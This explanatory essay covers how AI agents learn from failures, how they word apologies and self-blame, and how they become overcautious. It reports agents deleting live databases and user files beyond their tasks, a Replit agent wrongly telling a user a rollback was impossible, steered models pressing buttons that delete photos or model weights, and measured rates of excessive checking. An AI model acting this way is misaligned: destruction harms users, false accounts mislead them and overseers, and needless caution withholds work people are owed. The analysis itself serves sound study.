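Anti-Persistence relies on past records, but records of failure can do harm if they remain in the context. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulated household tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025. They stopped an attempt partway and inserted up to three turns in which the agent tried an impossible action and received an error message. The agent then continued with the same household and the same number of actions left. For comparison, they inserted an equal amount of neutral text into copies of the same attempt.

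The table shows the change in the success rate, in percentage points, compared with leaving the record alone.

| Point of insertion | Turns inserted | Failed actions | Neutral text | Extra loss from failure text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through | 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | 3.8 |
| A quarter of the way through | 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | 1.9 |
| A quarter of the way through | 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | 2.6 |
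| Halfway through | 1 | −4.3 | −2.3 | 2.0 |
| Halfway through | 2 | −6.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| Halfway through | 3 | −8.8 | −5.9 | 2.9 |

This is a causal test, because everything except the inserted text stayed the same. Failure text lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text of equal length. Length mattered too, since neutral text alone accounted for about two thirds of the loss with three inserted turns. The researchers repeated the tests at the quarter-way point three times, with similar results.

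They also deleted real failures from the record. Removing one failed turn raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and removing two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. Deletion also shortens the context, so these gains can't be attributed only to removing the failure content. The two ranges also come from different sets of attempts, because only some attempts had two failures to remove.

The correlations in the same paper are much larger. Without interference, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of attempts with no failed actions, but in only 6.7% of those where failures took up at least 40% of the text. GPT-5.1 succeeded in 80.5% of attempts without errors and 33.3% of those with them. Most of these gaps probably have other causes. Hard tasks produce more errors and are also more likely to end in failure, and an agent that is already stuck fills its record with error messages.

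Wang, An and colleagues then trained models to make fewer invalid actions. In all six settings, this led to higher success rates than training on final results alone. For Qwen3-8B on the household tasks, the rate rose from 31.2% to 41.2%. The settings with the largest reductions in failure text also had the largest gains in accuracy. This is another correlation, and the gains could also come from the agents wasting fewer turns on invalid actions.

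The experiment gives developers a reason to keep failed commands and error messages out of the context once the agent has learned what it can from them. The full record of the deleted table, for example, can stay in storage while the next agent sees only the lesson. The experiment doesn't show that lessons about mistakes are harmful, because the inserted errors contained nothing useful, whereas a good lesson explains how to avoid a failure.

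### Lessons linked to their evidence

However, an agent that sees only the lesson can't find out if it is wrong. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, examined 355 failures across five memory systems, all on tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model judged the causes and found that in 52% of the failures, the agent went wrong by following something in its memory. The item was false in 70 of these cases and didn't apply to the task in 41. The agent misused a sound item in 45 cases and overlooked a better one in 28.

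One false rule from ExpeL was for a task much like the one with the mug and the desk lamp. It stated that a task to look at an object under a lamp is complete once the object is next to the lit lamp. An agent that followed the rule switched on a lamp beside a vase and stopped, but the task required it to hold the vase. One of the attempts behind the rule already showed that holding the object was necessary. A pencil lay beside the lit lamp for several turns, but the task ended only when the agent picked up the pencil.

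Lee and colleagues' own system, WikiTrace, keeps that kind of evidence available to the agent. Each lesson describes what to do and when it does and doesn't apply, and names the attempt it came from and whether that attempt succeeded. It links to a summary of why the attempt succeeded or failed, and to the full trajectory. The agent starts with all the lessons in its context and has instructions to open the linked files if a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed attempt, or if an action fails.

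The researchers tested WikiTrace on eight sets of tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The average score was 79.5 without memory, 80.3 with ExpeL, 81.7 with ReasoningBank and 90.2 with WikiTrace. Agents that received WikiTrace's lessons without the linked evidence scored 87.0, so the lessons provided most of the improvement. ExpeL's low score may understate what it can do, because the researchers had to remove its retries to fit their test, which left it with no failed attempts to learn from.

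Access to the evidence also reduced the harm. Among tasks the agent usually solved without memory, it failed 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% when it could also consult the evidence. When run again without memory, it failed 9.7% of these tasks, because its behavior varies between attempts.

Lessons from failed attempts were riskier than lessons from successes, but also more useful. On crafting and science tasks, agents did better with lessons from failures alone than from successes alone, and best with both. Agents given only lessons from failures, without evidence, failed 9.3% of the crafting tasks they could usually solve. Including evidence lowered this to 7.1%.

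Some of the difference between 87.0 and 90.2 may come from treating lessons as claims that could be wrong, rather than from the linked files. WikiTrace's instructions encourage the agent to question its lessons, and the comparison version left those instructions out. Even in attempts where the WikiTrace agent never opened a file, it did better than the comparison version and reported using fewer lessons.

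WikiTrace's success with stored lessons seems to conflict with the results for Anti-Persistence. One likely reason for the difference is that WikiTrace built its memory once, from attempts made without any memory, and then froze it. Bad lessons could not influence new records and produce more bad lessons, as they could over the ten rounds in the other study. The two studies also used different models. Both methods keep the original records, so a later agent can draw a different conclusion from them.

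### Learning without outside feedback

All of this assumes that someone or something can tell whether an attempt succeeded. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang and colleagues, 2023) reported that models such as GPT-4 often gave worse answers to reasoning questions after reviewing their first answers without outside feedback. Some earlier successes had depended on using the correct answer to decide when to stop revising, which kept the model from changing an answer that was already right. In the Reflexion paper's Rust experiment, reflection without tests also made the agent do worse.

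The finding mostly describes older models. Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before they answer, and these models often catch their own errors as they reason. Agents also get feedback from their surroundings that a model answering a question lacks. On the simulated apps, ACE raised the average score from 42.4% to 57.2% without seeing a correct answer, because the agent could tell whether its code had run.

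Where such signals are missing, learning is less reliable. When ACE learned from a stream of financial documents without the correct answers, its accuracy at labeling figures fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. Under the same conditions, its accuracy on a task involving financial calculations rose from 67.5% to 78.5%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that when an agent has no dependable feedback, misleading signals can contaminate its notes.

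A model's own verdict can be good enough to learn from, even if it is often wrong. The model that judged attempts for ReasoningBank was right about 73% of the time on the shopping tasks, and the agent still improved. Ouyang and colleagues also simulated judges of different quality and found that results differed little between 70% and 90% accuracy. A judge that always misses the same kind of mistake is a bigger problem than one that makes occasional errors across many tasks. Even a correct verdict can lead to bad advice if the agent draws a lesson from a failure that happened by chance.

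In the case of the deleted table, every command in the agent's record worked, so a judge that saw only the record would probably count the attempt as a success. ReasoningBank would then extract a strategy from the attempt, perhaps to find the table by name and run the command. To prevent that, the company would have to pass its customers' complaints on to the system that writes the lessons.

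## Self-blame in what agents say and do after an error

An agent that has destroyed something has to tell the user, and it often does this before writing a lesson for later tasks. Several of these messages have made the news because they read like confessions.

### What agents wrote after real losses

In April 2026, Cursor, a programming agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the customer database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, and that the company recovered its data two days later.

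The company's founder, Jer Crane, reported that when the agent had to explain itself, it produced a "written confession" listing the safety rules it had broken. The agent had found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting the storage volume that held the database. It wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything, and added, "I should have asked you first or found a non-destructive solution."

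That last sentence is a fairly good upward counterfactual, because the agent could have asked, and its rules already required explicit permission for destructive actions. But the passage Crane quoted covers only the agent's own decision, not how an agent on a routine task came to have the power to delete the whole database. Crane raised that problem himself, writing that "This isn't a story about one bad agent or one bad API" and criticizing the industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it builds protections.

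In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in old lecture notes. While he was at lunch, Claude deleted a year of constitutional law notes and his current syllabus. He recovered everything through Dropbox.

Baude published the message he found when he came back. According to Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), Claude reported the deletion before he had noticed it. Claude named the missing files, said it had not yet tried to fix anything, and asked whether he could restore them through Dropbox or wanted it to try. It also said it had found one wrong page reference but had not edited the notes.

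For someone who has just lost a year of notes, the most important detail in the message is whether the files can be restored, and news sites translated it differently. In Sina's Chinese version, the files had not yet been restored, while in PC Format's Polish report, *Masz prawo być zły* (2026), they could not be restored. The Chinese version fits better with Claude's question about Dropbox.

Tom's Hardware quoted a second message from Claude in the headline of *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*: "You're right to be angry. I deleted your files through my own carelessness." The first message helped Baude decide what to do next. In the second, Claude gave carelessness as the cause, but that could describe almost any accident and doesn't identify which command was wrong or which check was missing.

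Other agents have been much blunter. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a programmer's home directory for a temporary backup, deleted it, and wrote "Sorry, typo." InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes a case from September in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, deleted 48,218 working files in under two minutes. It was clearing out a test copy containing 614 folders that were really pointers to the programmer's own files, and it followed them. It told him, in translation, "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something."

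### Four things an agent can mean by "my fault"

These messages combine kinds of statement that a review should keep apart. The table gives an example of each from the invented case of the deleted customer table.

| Statement | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the act | "I ran the deletion without checking which database was active." | The trajectory contains the command and no check. |
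| Apologizing | "I'm sorry that your customers' data is gone." | There is little to check. It expresses regret or concern. |
| Accepting too much of the cause | "This was entirely my fault." | The account's permissions and the six-hour-old backup also contributed, so this is false. |
| Condemning oneself in general | "I'm careless and can't be trusted with databases." | One attempt can't establish this. It would take a record of many attempts. |

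Self-blame here means blaming oneself more than the evidence supports, which covers only the last two rows. An agent can take full responsibility for an act without either. It can also apologize at length without taking any responsibility, for example by writing that it is deeply sorry for any inconvenience.

An agent that takes too much of the blame makes the review less accurate, though it may look honest. If the company believes the database agent's claim that the loss was entirely its fault, the company has less reason to change the account's permissions. Models may lean this way when the other party is a person. GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles in 94 of 100 cases that Li and colleagues designed to be ambiguous.

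When an agent condemns itself in general terms, it replaces a claim about one decision with a claim about its character. That claim could be true, but the company would need numbers to know. If the agent had done 200 similar jobs and lost data in one of them, its estimated success rate would be 200/202, or about 99%, using the same method as for tools A and B. The company might decide that this is still too low for work on a live database and require approval for deletions. It couldn't judge the risk from "I'm careless" alone.

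The best-known examples of self-condemnation came from Google's Gemini models in mid-2025. Users posted messages in which Gemini, stuck on a programming problem, called itself a fool and said it was quitting. In one message that Business Insider reported that August, Gemini wrote that it was a disgrace to its profession, its family and its species, then repeated "I am a disgrace" dozens of times.

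Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, called this an "annoying infinite looping bug" and joked that Gemini was not having that bad a day. Google DeepMind told Ars Technica that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and that the company had already released updates to address it.

Looping is a plausible explanation for the repetition. A language model continues the text in its context, so each copy of a sentence can make another copy more likely. Looping doesn't explain why the repeated sentence was an insult aimed at the model itself. The model may have learned to write this way from frustrated programmers, whose complaints are common online, but Google didn't publish an analysis that would settle this.

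### What "if only" costs people

In people, upward counterfactuals and self-blame often go together, and both are associated with feeling worse. *Upward counterfactual thinking and depression* (Broomhall, Phillips and colleagues, 2017) combined 42 results from studies with 13,168 people in total. The average correlation between upward counterfactual thinking and depressive symptoms was *r* = 0.26. Correlations with regret were about as strong.

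A correlation of 0.26 means that upward counterfactual thinking accounts for about 7% of the variation in depressive symptoms (0.26² ≈ 0.07). If both measures follow a bell curve, about 58% of people who have these thoughts more than average would also have above-average symptoms, compared with 42% of the others. The link is modest, and many people think "if only" without being depressed.

It's also unclear what causes the correlation. Frequent thoughts about how the past could have gone better might lead to depression, depression might lead to those thoughts, or a serious loss might cause both. The correlation was similar in studies that measured symptoms later than the thoughts, which is some evidence that the thoughts are not merely a symptom. But people who were already becoming depressed when the study began would produce the same pattern. Some depression questionnaires also ask about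 guilt and self-criticism, so part of the correlation may come from measuring nearly the same thing twice.

Some experiments have found that upward counterfactuals, or thoughts about how things could have gone better, cause people to feel worse for a short time. Researchers can't ethically try to make people depressed this way, so the evidence about lasting harm remains correlational.

People who had little or no part in causing a death may still think about what they could have done to prevent it. Davis, Lehman and colleagues (1995), in *The Undoing of Traumatic Life Events*, interviewed people who had lost a spouse or child in a road accident, and parents whose babies had died of sudden infant death syndrome. Many imagined ways the death might not have happened, and they tended to change something they had done or failed to do, more than something other people had done. Those who had such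 thoughts more often were more distressed, even after the researchers allowed for how much they thought about the death in general.

In *Self-Blame Following a Traumatic Event* (1996), Davis and colleagues studied people with spinal cord injuries from accidents. Self-blame was related to how far people thought they could have avoided the accident, not just to whether they had caused it. A person can slip from "I could have prevented this" to "I am to blame for this", although the second statement doesn't follow from the first. For example, a parent whose baby died might have prevented the death by looking in five minutes earlier, but had no reason to do so.

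An agent's review can contain the same faulty inference whether or not the agent feels anything. For example, if an engineer had secretly pointed the test database's name at the live database, a check would still have saved the table, but the agent would have had no reason to run it.

### Training models on self-belittling replies

Self-condemning text could also affect how a model behaves. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for this from an experiment based on cognitive therapy. In the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory, a general belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes how a person reacts to events, explains them and decides whether to try. The paper uses "belief" to mean a pattern of responses and does not claim that models experience anything.

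They trained ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion weights, on short first-person reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. GPT-4o had written each reaction to reflect one of six beliefs: being worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, incapable or capable. Each version of a model learned from about 343 reactions that reflected a single belief. The events and questions were the same for all six beliefs, and the reactions rarely named the belief.

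The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire of 96 situations, each with six possible replies. Parts of it dealt with matters not covered in training, such as how the respondent would cope or explain what had happened. On those parts, the models chose the trained belief 16.7% of the time before training. Training raised this by 14 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model.

The most important result for agents came from factual questions with an "I don't know" option. The researchers compared models trained on "incapable" reactions with models trained on "capable" ones, in five sets from three model families. Without the option, both versions got about the same number of questions right, so the training had not erased knowledge. With the option, the "incapable" version was 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to reply "I don't know" to questions both versions could answer correctly. It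 was also 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to stop after being told that an answer was wrong.

Wu and colleagues tested several simpler explanations for the broader change on the questionnaire:

- **Any training might have this effect.** Training on emotionally neutral replies to the same events did not produce the same pattern.
- **The questionnaire might resemble the training text.** None of its replies appeared in that text, and removing the most similar items changed the results by at most 2.2 points.
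- **A few revealing sentences might give the belief away.** Sentences from which the belief was hard to infer still affected the parts of the questionnaire that training had not covered, although the total effect was smaller.
- **The models might just have become more negative.** General negativity accounted for some of the change, but a model's choices moved toward its own trained belief more than toward other beliefs of the same kind.

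The last explanation is harder to dismiss for "I don't know" answers. In four of the five sets, the gap between "incapable" and "capable" models was 6.8 to 15.8 points, while the other pairs of opposite beliefs produced gaps of at most 3.2. In the fifth, which used Gemma-4-E4B, the gap was 11.9 points, but the other pairs also produced gaps of 7.4 and 6.2. Negativity of any kind seems to have made that model less likely to answer.

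The comparison is also between two trained models rather than a trained model and an ordinary one. Some of the difference could come from "capable" models answering more readily than usual, so a developer can't use the ratio of 2.7 to 5.6 to estimate how much self-belittling text would change an ordinary model.

The format of the text also mattered. The researchers presented the same sentences as the model's own replies, as the thoughts of a person named Sam, as entries in a record of the model's thoughts, or as examples on a therapy worksheet. The table shows how many percentage points each format moved the questionnaire choices toward the trained belief.

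| Format of the training text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Sam's thoughts | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| A record of the model's thoughts | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Worksheet examples | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

A written self-review looks most like the record of thoughts, which had a substantial effect, though a smaller one than direct replies. So labeling self-condemning text as a log entry or an example would probably not make it harmless as training data.

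This experiment trained models on hundreds of consistent examples. It did not test what happens when an agent makes a real mistake, writes one harsh review and reads it before the next task. In a part of the study a little closer to that situation, the researchers left the weights unchanged and put the belief in the prompt, as a single sentence or a longer description. The questionnaire choices also moved toward the belief in all ten models. Prompts reproduced the effects on behavior in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, and both exceptions were competence-related tasks in Qwen3-8B.

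A lesson in an agent's context is also part of its prompt, so "I am careless with databases" could plausibly affect work unrelated to databases. But the researchers wrote those prompts to describe a personality, and used the most effective of several versions in the comparison. One harsh sentence may not have as large an effect, since a lesson would normally appear alongside instructions, tool descriptions and evidence that the agent can do the work.

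The risk is greater if developers train models on self-reviews, because the same kind of sentence could then appear in thousands of examples. Counterfactual Distillation avoids much of this problem by leaving the lesson out of the training text, so the model doesn't learn to imitate any self-description the lesson contains.

### What developers ask for

In a document it calls a constitution, Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude can make mistakes, including serious ones. It wants Claude to care about the consequences, take ownership and try to learn, as a mature adult would, but "without excessive anxiety, self-flagellation, or perfectionism." It also doesn't want Claude's sense of security to depend on approval, performance or avoiding mistakes.

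The instructions Anthropic has published for its Claude apps are more practical. Anthropic asks Claude to admit what went wrong, focus on solving the problem, and avoid "self-abasement" and excessive apology.

By this standard, Claude's first message to Baude was close to ideal, since it named the lost files and asked about recovery. The message about carelessness is more debatable, because it accepts responsibility directly but offers a character flaw instead of an explanation. "Sorry, typo" is not self-abasing, but it hardly seems to take the loss of someone's home directory seriously.

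These documents describe what Anthropic wants, but the incidents show that a model may behave differently. The documents also come from only one company. Google's response to Gemini's messages suggests that Google didn't want them either, but fixing a bug is different from publishing a standard for how a model should respond to its mistakes.

### Plain ownership or contrition

One reason for an agent to own its mistake plainly is that the user needs to know what happened. After a deletion, someone has to find out what is missing and stop further damage, sometimes quickly, because new data can overwrite deleted files. In the database case, the agent could write only what helps the company decide what to do: "I deleted the customers' table from the live database. I hadn't checked which database was active. The latest backup is six hours old. I've stopped, and I haven't tried to restore anything."

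A dramatic confession can distract from that information, or be wrong about it. In July 2025, an agent from the programming company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. It wrote that it had "panicked" and told him he could not roll the database back. Lemkin tried anyway, and the rollback worked. The agent had readily taken the blame, but if Lemkin had believed the rest of its account, he would have lost recoverable data.

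Users may also treat an agent's confession as a reliable explanation of the error. A model can say "I panicked" because people often give that explanation after accidents, even if that isn't why the agent acted. The record of commands is better evidence of what happened.

Contrition still has some value. A user who has lost a year of work may reasonably find a bare list of deleted files cold. An apology acknowledges that the loss matters to someone, and a serious tone can warn a skimming user that the message isn't routine. "Craig, stop and read this" gave that warning effectively without an apology.

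Research on human apologies supports a middle position. In *An Exploration of the Structure of Effective Apologies*, Lewicki, Polin and Lount (2016) asked 755 people to rate apologies with different elements. Acknowledging responsibility mattered most, followed by offering to repair the damage. Expressing regret, explaining the mistake and promising not to repeat it came next, and asking for forgiveness mattered least. Participants were judging imagined apologies from people, so the ranking might differ for software, but the findings give little support to the idea that users need an agent to condemn itself.

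When an agent says "I won't do this again," the promise may be empty, because the agent may begin the next session with no memory of the conversation. A person would at least remember making the promise. The agent can instead honestly say that it has stored a lesson, if it has, or tell the user how to add one.

A third position is that all of this text is imitation. Language models learned from human writing, where people who have caused harm apologize, explain themselves and sometimes call themselves idiots. Training may strengthen this habit in models if the people who rate their answers prefer humble ones. On this view, an apology isn't evidence of remorse, nor is a reply like "Sorry, typo" evidence of callousness.

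The incidents fit this view fairly well. Claude's tone had no obvious relation to the size of the loss. It was blunt about losing 48,218 files and apologized more fully for losing one professor's notes. The users' messages probably mattered, since "You're right to be angry" reads like a reply to an angry person. The expected audience can matter too, as Anthropic found when it questioned Claude Mythos 5 about its security incident. But these cases can't show what usually determines the tone, because they involved different models and circumstances, and newspapers choose the most striking quotations.

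Self-blaming text can change a model's behavior even if it is pure imitation. Wu and colleagues trained models on reactions that another language model had made up, and the models' behavior changed. Developers therefore have a reason to keep "I am incapable" out of training data and lessons, whether or not the words reflect an inner state.

One short "I'm sorry" followed by the facts and an offer to help seems best for most users. It gives them everything they need and avoids claims about the agent's character that neither the agent nor the user can check.

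### Whether any of this is distress

Nobody knows whether language models can feel distress, and what they write after a mistake is weak evidence either way. A model could write "I am a disgrace" without feeling anything, or write a calm report while in some state that matters morally, particularly if developers have trained it to sound calm.

Anthropic's constitution treats Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain and says Anthropic especially wants to avoid Claude systematically masking negative internal states, if it has any. Training a model to write composed messages about its errors can conflict with that aim. Researchers would learn less from what a model writes about itself if training had removed everything that sounded like distress.

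Another kind of evidence comes from models' internal activity. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) recorded this activity in 25 models, with 2 to 72 billion weights, as the models read sentences about pain, defined broadly to include humiliation and repeated failure. They then subtracted the average activity for comparison sentences about things like fear, anger and harmless physical sensations. This gave a pattern, or direction, associated with pain in particular.

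This direction was active when a conversation involved harm to the model, but not when the model observed a user's suffering. When the researchers added the direction to a model's activity, its answers went from vague discomfort to statements of worthlessness and failure. Adding the direction or training the models further also affected the choices of some Qwen 2.5 models. They pressed buttons that would delete a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% normally.

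The models pressed the buttons even when doing so brought no relief or other benefit. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the pattern seems to disrupt the avoidance of harm more than it produces attempts to escape. The 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on factual questions barely changed, so general confusion is not an obvious explanation.

The experiment suggests that language about worthlessness can be connected to internal activity that also affects a model's behavior. It doesn't show that this activity occurs when an agent apologizes for deleting a file, because the researchers added the pattern themselves. They also leave open whether the models suffer. The pattern came from human descriptions of pain, and a system could represent those descriptions and act on them without feeling anything.

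A developer can decide what to keep from a review without knowing whether the agent felt anything about its mistake. The developer can keep the agent's original message in the full record, where researchers can study it, and store only the situation, the action and the evidence as a lesson. A lesson such as "Print the active database before deleting a table" works equally well whatever the agent felt.

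## How one failure can make an agent too cautious

An agent loses little time if it follows a lesson such as "Print the active database before deleting a table" before the occasional deletion. It gets much less done if it applies the lesson to every command, asks the user to confirm each one, and eventually refuses to delete anything. Overcaution means checking, asking, refusing or avoiding more than the risk justifies. Identifying it requires comparing the delays and unfinished work that the caution causes with the losses it prevents.

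### When a check is worth making

A check is worth making if

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of a loss without the check, *L* is the size of the loss and *C* is the cost of the check. This assumes that the check always catches the problem. If it works only some of the time, the left side has to be multiplied by the chance that it works.

Suppose a thorough check of the database connection takes two minutes and guards against losing 600 minutes of work. The check saves time on average if the chance of that loss is above 2/600, or about 0.33%.

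Suppose also that the agent does many routine database jobs and puts the risk of a loss at 0.1% per job. A Beta(1, 999) prior expresses this estimate with about as much confidence as 1,000 earlier jobs with one loss among them. After one more job, which ends in a loss, the estimate becomes

(1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 999 + 1) = 2/1001 ≈ 0.2%

The estimated risk has doubled, but the expected loss is still only 1.2 minutes per job, so a two-minute check on every job isn't worth it. Even a second loss on the next job would raise the estimate to only about 0.3%.

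The result depends on how much experience is behind the first estimate. If the same 0.1% came from a tenth as much evidence, one loss would raise it to 1.1/101, or about 1.1%, and checking every job would make sense. A new agent may therefore be right to react more strongly than an experienced one.

A good diagnosis changes the calculation more than the failure itself does. Suppose one job in 25 involves two databases with a table of the same name, and all the losses happen in those jobs. The risk in those jobs is 25 × 0.2% = 5%, so a two-minute check saves an expected 30 minutes in each of them and nothing in the others.

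| Policy | Minutes spent on checks per 1,000 jobs | Expected minutes lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Check every job | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Check only when the names are ambiguous | 80 | 0 | 80 |

If the diagnosis were only half right, and half the losses came from other jobs, the last policy would take 680 minutes, still the least of the three.

Needless questions take up a person's time and can make them less careful when an important one comes. In a survey of software practitioners reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. In a small study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants were content with fewer confirmations when the agent was accurate, and one said that checking every step would be worse than doing the job alone.

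Automatic checks can require much less effort. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a tool that examines commands before an agent runs them. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands but also flagged 10% of valid ones. If one command in 100 were invalid, only about 9% of its alarms would be genuine. A version that checked only a command's syntax and whether the program it calls exists caught half the invalid commands with no false alarms. Neither version would have prevented the deletion of the customers' table, because the deletion command was valid.

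An agent may also calculate the risk correctly and then ignore the answer. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) describes poker-playing agents that stated the right rule and then broke it. In one hand, the agent's own numbers were well above its threshold for raising, but it held back because the hand seemed "marginal". Of 218 such errors, 99.5% were too passive and risk-averse. Telling the agents to apply the rule mechanically helped only partly, so having an ordinary program apply the threshold may be safer.

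### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain wrote that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001) named the hot stove effect after this remark in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They showed that learners who repeat whatever has worked become biased against options that at first seem worse than they are.

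The bias arises because the agent corrects only its overestimates. It keeps using a tool it overestimates, and later failures lower the estimate. But if it underestimates a tool, it stops using it and never sees the successes that would raise the estimate.

Suppose an agent drops a tool the first time it fails. If the tool works 90% of the time, the chance that the agent drops it within 20 uses is

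1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The agent will almost certainly abandon a good tool, and its memory will contain nothing afterwards to suggest that this was a mistake.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that using an option less often after poor results is enough to cause the bias. In its example, an option's results average zero in the long run. A learner tries it twice, then tries it ten more times if the first average was positive but only once more if it was negative. A first average of +1 is expected to fall to 1/6 after the ten extra tries, while a first average of −1 is expected to rise only to −2/3 after the single extra try. When the results have a standard deviation of 1, learners' final estimates average −0.14, and about 59% of them are negative.

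Denrell showed that even among learners who update their beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule, most underestimate the option when its results are normally distributed. Their estimates are still right on average. The bias fades with more trials, but an agent that has stopped trying the option won't get any more.

Language models don't always react to failure this way. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), three models, including GPT-4.1, chose between two planets for 100 rounds. One planet paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. At the least random setting, the models switched planets after only 1% to 10% of losses. But they also rarely went back to test the other planet, which would leave a wrong early impression uncorrected.

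Small models can even become more likely to choose an action after it fails. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), the probability that an agent would choose a particular call from four candidates rose from 0.06 before it tried the call to 0.54 after the call failed. The strongest sign that models can instead avoid an action after it fails is Nakayashiki's finding that they sometimes abandoned the better tool after writing a lesson about a chance failure.

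### Showing a lesson only when it applies

An agent can also become too cautious because it keeps reading advice about failures that aren't happening. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated online shop. ACE, the system that maintains a growing list of advice, had learned three recovery rules from an earlier task and kept them in the agent's context. On a later task, the agent found a product that matched the request but kept comparing alternatives and never bought anything.

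Advice such as "broaden the query" helps when searches keep returning nothing relevant, but if it is always in the context, the agent has to decide at every step whether it applies. Ji and colleagues found that ACE did better on new tasks when they removed the lessons about failures from its list. Removing the lessons also removes any help they would have given, so the researchers' own system, Sentry, stores them where the agent doesn't normally see them.

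At each step, Sentry examines the agent's action and its five most recent rounds of reasoning, action and observation. If the action is invalid, Sentry prompts the agent for a corrected one. If the agent is stuck, or is acting on something it never observed, Sentry diagnoses the failure and shows the agent up to five lessons from similar failures. It then monitors the next ten rounds without access to the task's score, and writes and stores a new lesson only if the agent has recovered.

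Some of the lessons are meant to prevent overcaution. One is to press the "Buy Now" button if the item meets the firm requirements, and another is to commit when an item page already shows enough evidence.

Ji and colleagues built each system's memory on 50 tasks and tested it on 50 others. They used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model. The web tasks came from recordings of real websites, and the score was the share of recorded steps that the agent completed in order.

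| Version | Online shop, average reward | Web tasks, share completed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.186 | 0.421 |
| ACE | 0.335 | 0.562 |
| ACE without its lessons about failures | 0.391 | 0.643 |
| Sentry without stored lessons | 0.251 | 0.533 |
| Sentry with a fixed set of lessons, shown after a matching failure | 0.364 | 0.651 |
| The same, with all the lessons also in the context throughout | 0.296 | 0.599 |
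| Sentry, adding lessons as it works | 0.495 | 0.729 |
| ACE and Sentry together | 0.555 | 0.789 |

The fixed-set versions give the clearest evidence, because they differed only in whether the agent could always see the lessons. Always showing them lowered both scores. In a separate test, when Sentry gave advice at every scheduled point instead of only after diagnosing a failure, the average reward in the shop fell from 0.468 to 0.136, below the 0.170 that the agent achieved with no help.

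The researchers also restored 200 moments at which Sentry had advised the agent, and continued each one with and without the advice. The agent recovered from the immediate problem in 60.5% of cases with the advice and 33.5% without it. The advised run's final score was higher in 74 pairs, lower in 25 and the same in 101. In a larger comparison on shopping, web tasks, simulated apps and software repairs, Sentry beat four other systems that intervene during a task.

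These scores measure success, not caution. Irrelevant lessons could also do harm by making the context longer, and the experiment did not test the same amount of neutral text. WikiTrace, the system that links lessons to their evidence, did well with every lesson in the context, although it used a different model and its lessons stated when they did not apply. Ji and colleagues tested only two models, and the same model acted as agent, detector and judge of recovery. People who examined 200 excerpts agreed with 86% of Sentry's decisions about whether to intervene.

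Sentry's trigger would not have saved the customers' table, because it fires only after a visible failure and nothing looked wrong until the table was gone. A lesson about an irreversible action has to appear before the action, in this case when the agent has read that there are two databases and is about to delete something. A program could detect that combination and show the lesson only then.

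### Needless checks, questions and refusals

Recent studies have found plenty of overcaution in agents, but none isolates an agent's own past failure as the cause. The overcaution often appears in agents that have not failed.

*Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on 48 programming tasks. The instructions stated how much checking was required in one version of each task, but left the agent to decide in the other. A program counted the runs with excessive checks, such as rerunning a test on unchanged code.

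| Model | Excessive checks, amount stated | Excessive checks, amount left open |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.6% | 64.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.7% | 78.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.4% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.4% | 97.9% |

The two columns use different thresholds, so the gap between them is only approximate. The extra checks didn't make success more likely. When Luo and colleagues compared successful runs of the same task by the same model, those with excessive checks typically took 1.46 times as long.

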